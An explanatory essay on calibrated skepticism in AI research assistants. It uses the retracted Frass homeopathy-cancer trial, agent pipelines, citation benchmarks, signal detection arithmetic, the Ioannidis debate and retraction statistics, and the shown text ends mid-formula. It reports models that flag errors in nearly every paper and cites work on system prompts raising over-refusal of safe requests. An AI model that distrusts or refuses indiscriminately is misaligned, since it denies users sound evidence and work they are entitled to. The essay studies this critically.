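# Calibrated skepticism toward published papers in AI research assistants

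## How AI research assistants use published papers

An AI research assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. Some search the whole web and are called "deep research" tools, while others search only the scientific literature. Both are research agents, meaning that the software chooses what to look up next and when to stop. When the sources are scientific papers, the quality of the report depends on the quality of the papers, and some are unreliable. Researchers have invented data, made errors that invalidate their results, or credited an effect to something that cannot cause it, and journals have published such work after peer review. Here, a paper is dubious if its central finding is probably unreliable because of fabrication, serious error or bias, and sound if its methods and data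 support that finding. Calibrated skepticism means doubting dubious papers more than sound ones, and by roughly the right amount.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether homeopathy would help their father, who has advanced lung cancer, live longer. The agent finds what looks like a direct answer in a 2020 trial published in *The Oncologist*, a peer-reviewed cancer journal. Michael Frass, a homeopath then at the Medical University of Vienna, led the trial. *Homeopathic Treatment as an Add-On Therapy May Improve Quality of Life* (Frass, Lechleitner and colleagues, 2020) described 150 patients with stage IV disease. Of these, 51 were randomly assigned to homeopathic remedies and 47 to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know which. The other 52 had no homeopathic treatment and served only as a comparison for survival. Median survival was 435 days with homeopathy, 257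 with placebo and 228 in the comparison group.

Six extra months would be a large gain for any add-on treatment at that stage, and no known process would let a homeopathic remedy slow a tumor. Homeopaths make their remedies by diluting a substance in steps and shaking it, often until not a single molecule of the substance is likely to remain.

*The Oncologist* withdrew its backing for the paper in November 2025, but an agent can easily miss that. The abstract still appears in a Swiss repository with no warning, and also on the page for the trial's data, *HINC dataset* (2021). A systematic review, *Homeopathy effects in patients during oncological treatment*, repeats the survival figures in detail. The agent may therefore find the same result three times and could mistake this for agreement between separate sources.

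### From question to report

Most current agents divide the work in much the same way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the components of Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, the two systems that in May 2026 led the open-source ranking on DeepResearch Bench, a common test of such tools. Each system consists of multiple language models with different roles.

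The work starts with a plan. In AI-Q, a separate planner drafts the report's outline, and in MS-Agent, the orchestrator, the model in charge of the others, writes a plan before any search has run. The assistant could start considering credibility at this stage. For example, a plan to collect trials of homeopathy and survival could include a search for criticism of each trial, so that the assistant also finds problems with the trials.

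The agent then searches for papers. Search engines mostly rank pages by how well they match the query, and the title of the Frass trial contains nearly every word the agent would type. At this point, software could look up the retraction status of each result or grade its methods. *Kurate* (2026), a pipeline that combines fixed checks with language-model agents, grades medical papers against a list of quality criteria. It links each judgement to a passage in the manuscript and keeps a record that a search tool could use.

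A model called the searcher then reads the search results and condenses them into snippets and summaries, which a researcher model turns into notes with citations. I would expect doubt to be lost in the notes.

An AI research assistant reduces a paper of dozens of pages to one line, such as "homeopathy extended median survival from 257 to 435 days". That line leaves out the dilution of the remedies and any odd details in the methods.

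The choice of models makes this worse. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano, its smallest model, for reading and the full GPT-5 as the orchestrator. AI-Q likewise uses a strong model at the top and a small one to write the notes. The model best able to recognize an absurd result therefore sees it mostly secondhand. Hirsch and colleagues, who compare the process to a game of telephone, sampled sentences from each stage of AI-Q and checked them against what that stage had received. Snippets cut from a single document had a mistake rate of 3.8%, but 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes contained an unsupported statement or a faulty citation. There is little reason to expect caveats to be passed on more accurately than facts.

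An agent can best weigh papers against each other during synthesis, when it combines several sources into one conclusion. *MagTrace* (2026), for example, is an agent that works out from the literature how the atoms in a material align magnetically. Two of its six tools check each paper's journal and retraction status. When its model sets a confidence score, agreement between independent research groups counts most, and a single unreplicated report should not score high. Journal quality and recency come second, and peer-review status shifts the score only slightly. If two findings contradict each other, the agent gets one more search and one more round of reading. Under rules like these, the Frass trial would count as one unreplicated report, no matter how many pages repeat it.

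Last, the orchestrator writes the report and attaches the citations. It could also attach a warning, if any doubts from earlier steps have been passed on to it.

None of the roles in AI-Q or MS-Agent, as Hirsch and colleagues describe them, involves judging whether a source is credible. A good model may do this without being asked, particularly on a topic as notorious as homeopathy, but developers know about the gap. *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a project on training models to search scientific papers, warns that agents may "retrieve and amplify outdated, retracted, or flawed studies" unless something assesses quality. Chatbots have already used retracted papers without warning readers, according to studies collected in *Dead Science Walking* (2026).

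### What peer review certifies

An agent that treats "peer-reviewed" as a sign that a paper is true has picked up a human habit. As *Kurate* points out, researchers who search the literature traditionally assume that reviewers have already removed the weak work. In peer review, an editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods as described could answer the question, whether the analysis fits, and whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. They rarely see the raw data and almost never repeat the work, so they are approving the study as reported and largely trusting that it happened that way.

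The Frass trial was reported as randomized, blinded and placebo-controlled, the design reviewers hope to see. The signs of trouble were outside the manuscript, in the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that keeps old versions. Norbert Aust, a retired engineer, and Viktor Weisshäupl, a retired anesthesiologist, compared that entry with the article. According to Retraction Watch's *Homeopathy for cancer paper extensively corrected after watchdog agency requested retraction* (2024), they found a protocol dated January 2011 that was not uploaded until July 2019 and that named a version of the statistics software not yet available in 2011. The number of participants, the length of follow-up and the grounds for excluding patients had all changed. In *A thorough analysis of Prof M Frass recent homeopathy trial* (2021), on Edzard Ernst's blog, they argued that someone had probably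 left out patients with bad outcomes after the fact.

The Austrian Agency for Research Integrity investigated and reached much the same view. Its investigators said the description of the trial as double-blind was "untrue" and the survival data were "fully implausible". In 2022 they asked the journal to retract the paper. Frass rejects the allegations as unfounded.

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. An expression of concern is a weaker notice from editors that a paper may be unreliable, often issued during an inquiry. A paper mill is a business that fabricates or mass-produces manuscripts and sells authorship of them.

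*The Oncologist* issued an expression of concern in October 2022. Two years later, instead of retracting the paper, it published a long correction stating that the omissions "do not affect the results of this study". It retracted the paper on November 24, 2025, after the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journal editors, became involved. An agent's view of this trial would thus have depended on when it searched. In 2021 it would have found a paper in good standing, and at the end of 2024 it would have found one whose editors had looked into the charges and stood by the results.

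Even the retraction is open to dispute. *Finally the long awaited retraction notice of the infamous study by Frass* (Ernst, 2025) reproduces the notice, which contains no finding of fraud. The editors cited only "continued uncertainty" and a loss of confidence in the results. Nine of the sixteen authors disagreed with the decision and one agreed. Ernst, a physician who had campaigned for the retraction, complains in *Trials and tribulations of responsible people trying to uphold scientific standards* (2026) that the editors never addressed the specific charges. By then other publications had cited the trial more than 60 times.

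Neurocritic's *RETRACTED FOR THE SECOND TIME* (2026) describes another such case, a randomized trial of "spiritual energy therapy" for mental health. One journal retracted the paper, a second published it anyway, and the publisher Wiley then retracted it again after critics complained.

Paper mills exploit the same trust on a larger scale, sometimes by corrupting peer review. *RETRACTION* (2025), Wiley's notice withdrawing a 2022 article on lung cancer cells, lists warning signs that include irrelevant citations, meaningless passages and "manipulated or compromised peer review". Wiley's investigation found at least one of the listed signs. Wiley did not name a mill, but mills leave these kinds of traces.

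### Two questions about one citation

If the agent's report contains the sentence "In a randomized trial, homeopathy extended median survival from 257 to 435 days" and cites Frass, a careful reader has to check both citation support and source reliability. Citation support is whether the cited paper contains what the report attributes to it, and source reliability is whether the paper itself deserves belief. The citation support here is perfect, but the journal that published the paper has disowned it.

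Tests of research agents have concentrated on support. The clearest example is an audit by Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research tools and split every answer into single statements. For each answer they then built two grids of ones and zeros, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. Grid C records which sources a statement cites. Grid F records which sources support it, as judged by a language model that read the full text. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that hold up:

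citation accuracy = (number of cells with a 1 in both C and F) ÷ (number of cells with a 1 in C)

An answer scores 4/7, or 57%, if four of its seven citations are to sources that back the statement. In August 2025, the deep research tools ranged from roughly 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep research mode scored highest, at 79.1%, and Perplexity's scored 58.0%. These scores are approximate because they rely on a model's verdicts about which sources back which statements, and those verdicts correlated with human checkers' at only 0.62.

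The formula doesn't measure whether a source is reliable. F is one if the source supports the statement, and the Frass paper does support the sentence about 435 days. Another of the audit's measures could penalize a skeptical agent. It counts a relevant statement as unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, so an agent that drew on the model's own knowledge of chemistry to say the result is probably wrong would get a lower score unless it also listed a source for that statement.

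Later work has refined the same measurement. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that the stronger ones nearly always gave working links to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Accuracy also fell as the agents searched more, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 79% with two tool calls to 17% with 150. Newer models may do better, but the improvement would still be in citation accuracy. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) scores reports on six dimensions, of which two concern citations and none concerns the soundness of the source. Hirsch and colleagues trace errors from stage to stage, but explicitly assume that what each model receives is faithful to its sources.

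A practical reason for emphasizing support over reliability is that support is easier to check. Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim means comparing two texts, while checking whether the paper is reliable may take a registry's history, a replication or an investigator with access to patient files. But even checks of support can give inconsistent results. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five automatic checkers over the same answers, which were generated with the prompting methods of two literature agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Depending on the checker, about 3% to 18% of citations were flagged as unsupported.

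An agent that tries to judge its sources can still pass on a dubious finding, as it would by telling the family about the 435 days, or dismiss a sound one. Simple rules make the second mistake more likely. *The Oncologist* once attached expressions of concern to three review papers on HER2, a gene that can contribute to breast cancer. According to Retraction Watch's *COPE's involvement leads to retraction of paper on homeopathy for lung cancer* (2025) and the site's earlier coverage of the journal, the papers contained errors, but the editor noted that other publications had confirmed their conclusions. Patients still receive drugs that target HER2, such as Herceptin. An agent that discarded every paper with a notice against it would have rejected a correct account of a standard treatment.

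An agent that checks papers only for impossible causes will miss some unreliable results. In 2026 *Nature* retracted a large randomized trial that had linked lung cancer survival to the time of day patients received immunotherapy. Fierce Pharma's *Nature retracts provocative PD-1 study* reports that, after a four-month investigation, the editors no longer had confidence in the integrity of the results. An effect of timing is chemically possible, so an agent that judged the trial by plausibility alone would not have flagged it.

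## Calibrated skepticism and blanket distrust

An agent that dismissed every paper would never repeat a result like the 435 days in the Frass trial, but it would never repeat a correct result either. Blanket distrust means lowering trust in all papers alike, and an agent that does this can look like a careful reader if its testers show it only bad papers. Testers can detect the problem by including sound papers and counting how often the agent trusts bad papers and how often it distrusts sound ones. Most of the measures for this come from medicine, where doctors have the same problem with tests for rare diseases.

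### Three agents and 1,000 papers

Suppose a search returns 1,000 papers, of which 30 are dubious and 970 are sound. The base rate is the share of dubious papers before anyone has examined them, here 3% (a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). Three agents go through the papers and flag papers they consider possibly dubious and worth checking.

Agent A flags 25 of the 30 dubious papers and 30 of the 970 sound ones. Agent B flags all 1,000 papers, and Agent C flags none.

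Sensitivity is the share of dubious papers that an agent flags. A flagged 25 of 30, or 83%. Specificity is the share of sound papers that the agent leaves unflagged, which for A is 940 of 970, or 97%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged papers that are dubious. Of the 55 papers A flagged, 25 were dubious, or 45%.

| Agent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
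|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 97% | 45% | 96.5% |
| B (flags everything) | 100% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| C (flags nothing) | 0% | 100% | no flags to judge | 97% |

Accuracy, the share of all papers that an agent classifies correctly, is a poor way to rank these agents. Agent C classifies 970 papers correctly without reading any, while Agent A classifies 965 correctly. Dubious papers are so rare in this pile that missing all 30 lowers accuracy less than wrongly flagging 30 sound ones and missing five.

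A's positive predictive value is only 45%, even though it wrongly flags just 3% of sound papers, because sound papers outnumber dubious ones by 32 to 1. That 3% amounts to 30 false flags. A flagged paper is still 15 times as likely to be dubious as one picked at random.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag is worth. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A flags 83.3% of dubious papers and 3.1% of sound ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of about 27. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this number gives the odds after it:

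30 : 970 × 27 ≈ 25 : 30

These odds correspond to the same 45%. When A doesn't flag a paper, the likelihood ratio is 0.17, and the chance that the paper is dubious falls from 3% to about 0.5%. B flags sound papers as often as dubious ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and doesn't change the chance that a paper is dubious.

If A works equally well on another set of papers, its likelihood ratio carries over, but its positive predictive value does not. In a set with 300 dubious papers out of 1,000, A would flag 250 of them and about 22 sound ones, so 92% of its flags would be right. With only 3 dubious papers out of 1,000, about 7% would be right. A developer who tested A on a set that was half dubious would report 96%, but users who ran it on ordinary search results, where dubious papers are rarer, would find that far fewer of its flags were right.

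Agents that give probabilities instead of simple flags can also be described in terms of discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to doubt dubious papers more than sound ones. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the stated thing is true. An agent can have either without the other. For example, an agent that gives each of the 1,000 papers a 3% chance of being dubious is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 3% are, but its estimates are no help in choosing which papers to believe. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) similarly notes that a model can score perfectly on expected calibration error, a common measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

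An agent could give every dubious paper a 60% chance of being dubious and every sound paper a 50% chance. Its numbers would be far off, but they would separate the papers perfectly, and a developer could fix them by relabeling its outputs. Relabeling couldn't help the agent that always answers 3%, because it gives every paper the same number. Agent A would have some calibration and some ability to separate the papers if it gave "about 45%" to the papers it flags and "about 0.5%" to the rest.

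### Doubting more without judging better

Signal detection theory explains how an agent can become more suspicious without getting better at telling dubious papers from sound ones. In the theory's simplest form, the agent gives each paper a single score for the strength of the evidence that it is dubious, and flags every paper that scores above a threshold. Dubious papers score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some honest papers look odd and some fabricated ones look flawless.

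Two quantities describe such an agent. The first, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in units of their spread, and it measures discrimination. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups, and it measures response bias, the general tendency to answer one way or the other. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

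d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate, also called sensitivity, although signal detection theorists often use "sensitivity" for d′ as well. FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound papers flagged. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Agent A has a d′ of 2.8 and a c of 0.45. A positive c means the agent leans against flagging.

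Suppose the developer tells A to be more suspicious, and the instruction moves only the threshold, so d′ stays at 2.8. If A now catches 29 of the 30 dubious papers, up from 25, the formulas imply that it also flags about 154 of the 970 sound ones, up from 30. Its positive predictive value drops from 45% to 16%. Someone who looked only at the dubious papers would see sensitivity rise from 83% to 97% and conclude that A had improved.

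An agent with a d′ of zero can't tell dubious papers from sound ones. If 30 of 1,000 papers are dubious and the agent flags 100 at random, it will flag about 3 dubious papers and 97 sound ones. If it flags 500, it will flag about 15 dubious papers and 485 sound ones. In both cases, only about 3% of its flags are right.

There is some evidence that instructions to language models mostly move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested this on refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, changed how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to bias models' judgments of texts also acted mainly on the threshold, although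 d′ moved by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Neither experiment involved judging scientific papers, but "be skeptical of your sources" is a similar kind of instruction, and I expect it to have a similar effect.

Telling the agent how rare dubious papers are may not fix this. In *Represented but misread*, models that had not yet been post-trained to act as assistants adjusted far too little to a base rate stated in the prompt. Post-trained versions of two of the models adjusted too much, by an amount that depended on the wording.

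Misinformation researchers have argued over the same distinction in people. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are browser games that expose players to common tricks of online misinformation, in the hope of "inoculating" them against it. Studies typically asked people to rate news items before and after playing, and reported that players came to trust fake news less. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five of these studies and included the ratings of true news. They used the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. A general shift toward distrust doesn't change this measure, because it covers every possible threshold for judging an item true.

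Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players rated more of everything as false. In one experiment the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.78, which could be chance, while the shift toward answering "false" was unmistakable. The shift occurred mainly with ambiguous headlines, and players who already had firm views about the items barely changed. Another study could hardly have detected this problem with its original design, which had 18 fake headlines and three true ones, and the researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis.

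Later experiments have had mixed results. When four teams repeated an earlier *Bad News* experiment with a larger number of true tweets, playing the game lowered belief in the true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in the false ones. In 2022, online experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong tested fact checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these reduced belief in false claims, but most also reduced belief in true ones. Only fact checks in the United States clearly widened the gap between how people rated true and false claims. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

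The main reply, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal and quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation works "without inducing response bias". One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped create the inoculation approach, so they are not neutral, but their pool is much larger, and I would give it more weight on whether the games work. But both camps now use the same method, and neither would accept a fall in belief in fake news as proof of better judgment.

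### What each mistake costs

An agent with fixed discrimination still has to put its threshold somewhere, and the right place depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Call the cost of missing a dubious paper M and the cost of falsely flagging a sound one F. If a paper has probability p of being dubious, letting it through costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

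p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the agent should flag any paper with more than a 10% chance of being dubious. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, it should flag only papers with at least an 80% chance.

The same reasoning applies to the agents in the example. A is better than C, which never flags, as long as a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false flag. The more suspicious version of A is better than the original only if a miss is more than 31 times as bad, and B, which flags everything, is better than the original A only if a miss is more than 188 times as bad. Misses may be that much worse in some tasks, such as choosing the dose for a first trial in humans, but someone should check every source in those tasks anyway.

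For the family asking about homeopathy and lung cancer, a miss is worse than a false flag. They might spend money and their father's remaining energy on remedies that do nothing, whereas a false flag would take a few minutes to check. In other cases, a false flag can be worse. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that failing to believe the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood, and compare people who reject the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines with people who believe that 5G towers cause the disease. The first group goes unvaccinated, while the second may vandalize some towers. An agent that talked a patient with HER2-positive breast cancer out of Herceptin because of a notice on a review paper would do more harm than one that missed the notice.

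The harm from a false flag depends largely on what the agent does next. If the agent looks up the trial's registry entry, it wastes one search. If it removes the paper from the report, the loss may be small when the paper is one of twelve similar trials, but when it is the only trial of a treatment for a rare disease, the report loses all the evidence. A single agent can therefore sensibly use several thresholds: a low one for checking a paper, a higher one for warning the reader, and a very high one for leaving the paper out. Too many warnings also do harm, because a reader who finds one beside every citation can't tell which ones matter.

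### The argument that most findings are false

Agent B's defenders could say that its policy looks foolish only because the example assumes a 3% base rate. If most published findings were false, an agent that distrusted all of them would be right more often than wrong. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) makes the best-known argument for that premise. As *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out, the argument follows the logic of medical tests, with hypotheses in place of patients and a significance test in place of the diagnosis.

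Ioannidis's argument starts from R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests. If a field tests 1,100 hypotheses and 100 of them are true, R is 0.1.

He then assumes that researchers announce a finding whenever a result is statistically significant, usually at p < 0.05. A false hypothesis passes that test 5% of the time by chance, a rate he writes as α. A true one passes with a probability equal to the study's power, which he writes as 1 − β and which grows with the size of the study and of the effect. With power of 80%, the field gets 80 true findings and 50 false ones, so 62% are true. With power of 20%, it gets 20 true and 50 false, and only 29% are true. In general:

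positive predictive value = (1 − β)R ÷ (R − βR + α)

Ioannidis also accounts for bias. Of the analyses that should have come out negative, he defines u as the share that researchers report as findings anyway, for instance because they excluded certain patients afterward or switched to a more flattering outcome. If u is 10%, the field with 80% power gains 95 false findings and only 2 true ones, which lowers the share of its findings that are true from 62% to 36%.

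The last step is Ioannidis's judgment that most real research has some combination of long odds, small studies and substantial bias. He estimates that a finding from a good randomized trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. The figure falls to about 25% for small early-phase trials, 20% for well-powered exploratory epidemiology, and close to zero for searches through thousands of genes.

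Nobody disputes the arithmetic up to the point where bias enters. In their critique of Ioannidis's paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they call the proof partly circular. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a formula that makes their objection easier to see. The odds that a finding is true are R multiplied by the study's likelihood ratio, which without bias is (1 − β)/α. A study with 80% power has a ratio of 16, and adding 10% bias cuts this to about 5.7. Even an enormous study with no chance error could not get above 10, because one false hypothesis in ten would still produce a "finding". A hypothesis that started at 1 to 10 could then never do better than even odds. Goodman and Greenland note that the only designs to reach 50% in Ioannidis's estimates are the ones to which he had given at least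 a 50% chance in advance. They also object that the model treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.049.

In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) accepts the ceiling and concludes that researchers have to bring bias (u) below the pre-study odds (R) before a finding can be more than 50% credible. He adds that his formulas work with any p-value, that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and that even without bias most findings outside large or randomized studies would probably be false. The sizes of u and R remain in dispute, and nobody can observe either one directly. In *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, Wren (2005) objects that Ioannidis relies on published studies, so the more right he is, the less reliable his evidence is. This objection weakens his estimates for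 real fields more than his arithmetic, which doesn't depend on any studies.

Actual p-values give a partial check. In *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) extracted them from the abstracts of clinical trials published since 2000 in five leading medical journals. They used the distribution of significant results to estimate how many tests came out negative, including unpublished ones, and from that calculated that at most 13% of the significant results were false, with a range of 8% to 21%. Jager and Leek had earlier estimated 14% from 5,322 p-values. Both figures are close to the 15% that Ioannidis estimated for good trials, so there is less disagreement about these papers than the titles suggest.

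Schimmack and Bartoš warn against extending their figure to other journals or sciences. They also found heavy selection. About 70% of the results in the abstracts were significant, while their model implies that only 30% of the tests were. The method cannot detect fraud, so a fabricated trial with a tiny p-value would count as an especially convincing discovery.

Accepting all of Ioannidis's premises would not give an agent a reason to behave like Agent B. If 60% of findings in some field are false, B's flags are right 60% of the time, but they still have a likelihood ratio of 1 because B flags true and false findings alike. A false finding also doesn't mean the paper is dubious, since a careful study can be wrong by chance. Ioannidis's corollaries are more useful to an agent than his title. He argues that findings are less likely to be true when studies are small, effects are slight, analyses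 are flexible or financial interests are strong. These features differ from paper to paper, so they can help an agent tell which findings are more likely to be false.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) agree with Ioannidis that most published research findings are false, but show that repeating a study greatly raises the probability that its finding is true. Suppose two independent studies test each hypothesis in the field with 80% power and no bias. Both studies come out significant for about 64 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones, so 96% of the hypotheses that pass both tests are true. They also cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases in which only six of 166 repeatedly studied associations had replicated consistently. An agent that looked for repeat studies would have had good reason to trust those six and doubt most of the other 160.

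### Do language models distrust everything?

Some models behave much like Agent B when the question encourages it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) ran a follow-up test on about 34,000 articles from eight journals of MDPI, a large open-access publisher. Thelwall gave the full text to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the article contained "any clear errors" in the design or application of its research methods, and was instructed not to mention errors it was unsure about.

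Gemma 3 27B, from Google, reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of articles, depending on the journal. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B ranged from 58% to 95%, and DeepSeek R1 70B from 58% to 86%. DeepSeek often did not follow the answer format, so its figures leave out between a sixth and a third of the articles. The rates depended much more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall then checked 30 articles by hand. Some of the alleged errors did not exist, and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" instead of "decreasing". Two were plausible but too complex to be sure about.

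There is no answer key for these articles, and some must contain real methodological errors, so the test cannot measure the models' specificity. But the rates at which the models said yes limit how useful their answers could be. Suppose 3% of the articles were dubious and Gemma said yes to all of them. Because it also said yes to nearly every other article, only about 3% of its yeses would point to a dubious one. At a yes rate of 58%, the lowest for either of the other models, that share could be at most about 5%.

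When Thelwall asked the models whether the same articles had been retracted, they almost never said yes, so they were not suspicious in general. In signal detection terms, the wording of the question moved the threshold from one extreme to the other.

A model that distrusts everything would look good on a test that counts only the errors it catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false positives, so the scores don't show how often the same systems object to something correct.

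Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made four versions of each, one clean and three with planted errors. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In one abstract, a count of 14 dwarf galaxies became 140, and in another paper an upper limit on cosmic-ray energy became a lower limit. Twelve AI reviewers then wrote reports, and a panel of models from three companies decided which planted errors each report had identified.

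Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, caught 70.6%. It looks up cited papers and uses software to check equations and numbers.

Few of the flags on the clean copies were plainly wrong. Apart from two small open-weight reviewers, every system had a false-positive rate below 9% in astrophysics, and six of nine stayed below 10% in machine learning. Mathematics flags were the exception. Pooled over the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues, and they made up half of all false positives. These high rates may partly reflect how the flags were judged, since Skepthical's own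 mathematics module decided which mathematics flags were false. Judgments about general issues were also uncertain. The judges on the panel agreed closely on whether a report had caught a planted error, with correlations of about 0.9, but the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58 on whether a complaint about a clean paper was justified.

These rates don't show that leading models have escaped blanket distrust, because they measure something different from Thelwall's test. Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of flags on clean papers that are false, not the share of sound papers that get a flag. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were plainly wrong. Asked Thelwall's yes-or-no question, it might well have said yes about nearly all of the 15 papers. The rate can also rise when a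 system raises fewer false flags. On machine learning papers, detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but they also cut its total flags from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

Other differences favor the audit's systems. Thelwall's models were older and weaker, and asking whether there are "any clear errors" encourages a yes more than requesting a report does. Still, the hand check found hardly any serious errors where the models had answered yes, whereas the audit's panel upheld most complaints from the better systems. That is progress in finding flaws, but a valid complaint may have no bearing on whether to believe a paper. The mildest errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted include "affect" for "effect", and a reviewer that catches this typo is correct but gives no reason to doubt the result. An agent that lowered its trust in a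 paper for each valid complaint would end up distrusting almost everything.

Neither test was designed to include papers with invented data. Most of the audit's planted errors contradict something else in the paper or in a source it cites, so a careful reader could find them. A competent fabricator would leave no such contradiction. Aust and Weisshäupl had to check the trial registry to find what was wrong with the Frass trial.

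## Retractions: what they show and whether AI assistants notice them

The easiest way for an agent to check a paper is to look up whether the journal has retracted it. A retraction notice is strong evidence against a paper, but the lack of one means very little because journals retract few papers and often take years to do it. Many AI tools don't check for retractions, or check but leave the result out of their answers.

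### The records and the reasons

Most lookups rely on the same database of retractions. Retraction Watch, the news site that covered the Frass trial, compiles it, and Crossref, which registers identifiers for journal articles, now distributes it. The database lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), which reports on research by Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology. The database also includes papers with an expression of concern or a correction. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, uses it to provide a yes-or-no retraction flag. An agent can read the flag quickly, but it doesn't give the journal's reasons for the retraction.

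The reason for a retraction often determines whether the finding itself is in doubt. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes that earlier studies had found: fraud, mistakes, plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations. Fraud and mistakes undermine the evidence. Plagiarism and duplication usually mean the same result is available elsewhere, and a team that failed to get proper consent from its patients may still have measured them correctly. Sometimes the publisher is at fault, for example because it printed an article twice, and then the retraction doesn't cast doubt on the finding.

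Journals replace or reinstate some retracted papers. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet because of faults in how some sites had assigned participants, and at the same time published a reanalysis with much the same result. Thelwall and colleagues collected 219 high-profile papers with abstracts, of which journals had retracted and replaced 26 and reinstated one.

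Retraction notices also give incomplete reasons. Sokolov compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records, mostly from computer science. About seven in ten notices mentioned problems with peer review and about a third mentioned computer-generated text, but direct authorship misconduct accounted for less than 2% of cases. Authorship sales may still be common, because publishers cite only what they can prove and sellers work through private messages. In an experiment that the Estonian science site Novaator published in September 2026, getting a place on a finished paper took a few WhatsApp messages, 20 days and $800.

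### A rising rate from a low base

Raw counts of retractions rise partly because the number of papers rises. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, therefore counted retractions the way epidemiologists count cases of a disease, relative to the population at risk. They took 107 million journal articles and conference papers from 1992 to 2021, of which OpenAlex marked about 31,000 as retracted. For each year of publication they calculated:

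incidence = papers from that year that journals later retracted ÷ all papers from that year

For papers from 2021 it was 0.12%, or about one in 830.

They then compared three models of the 30 yearly values. In the first, incidence stayed constant; in the second, it changed by a fixed amount each year; and in the third, it changed by a fixed percentage. The third fitted by far the best:

incidence in year t = i₀ × e^(g(t − t₀))

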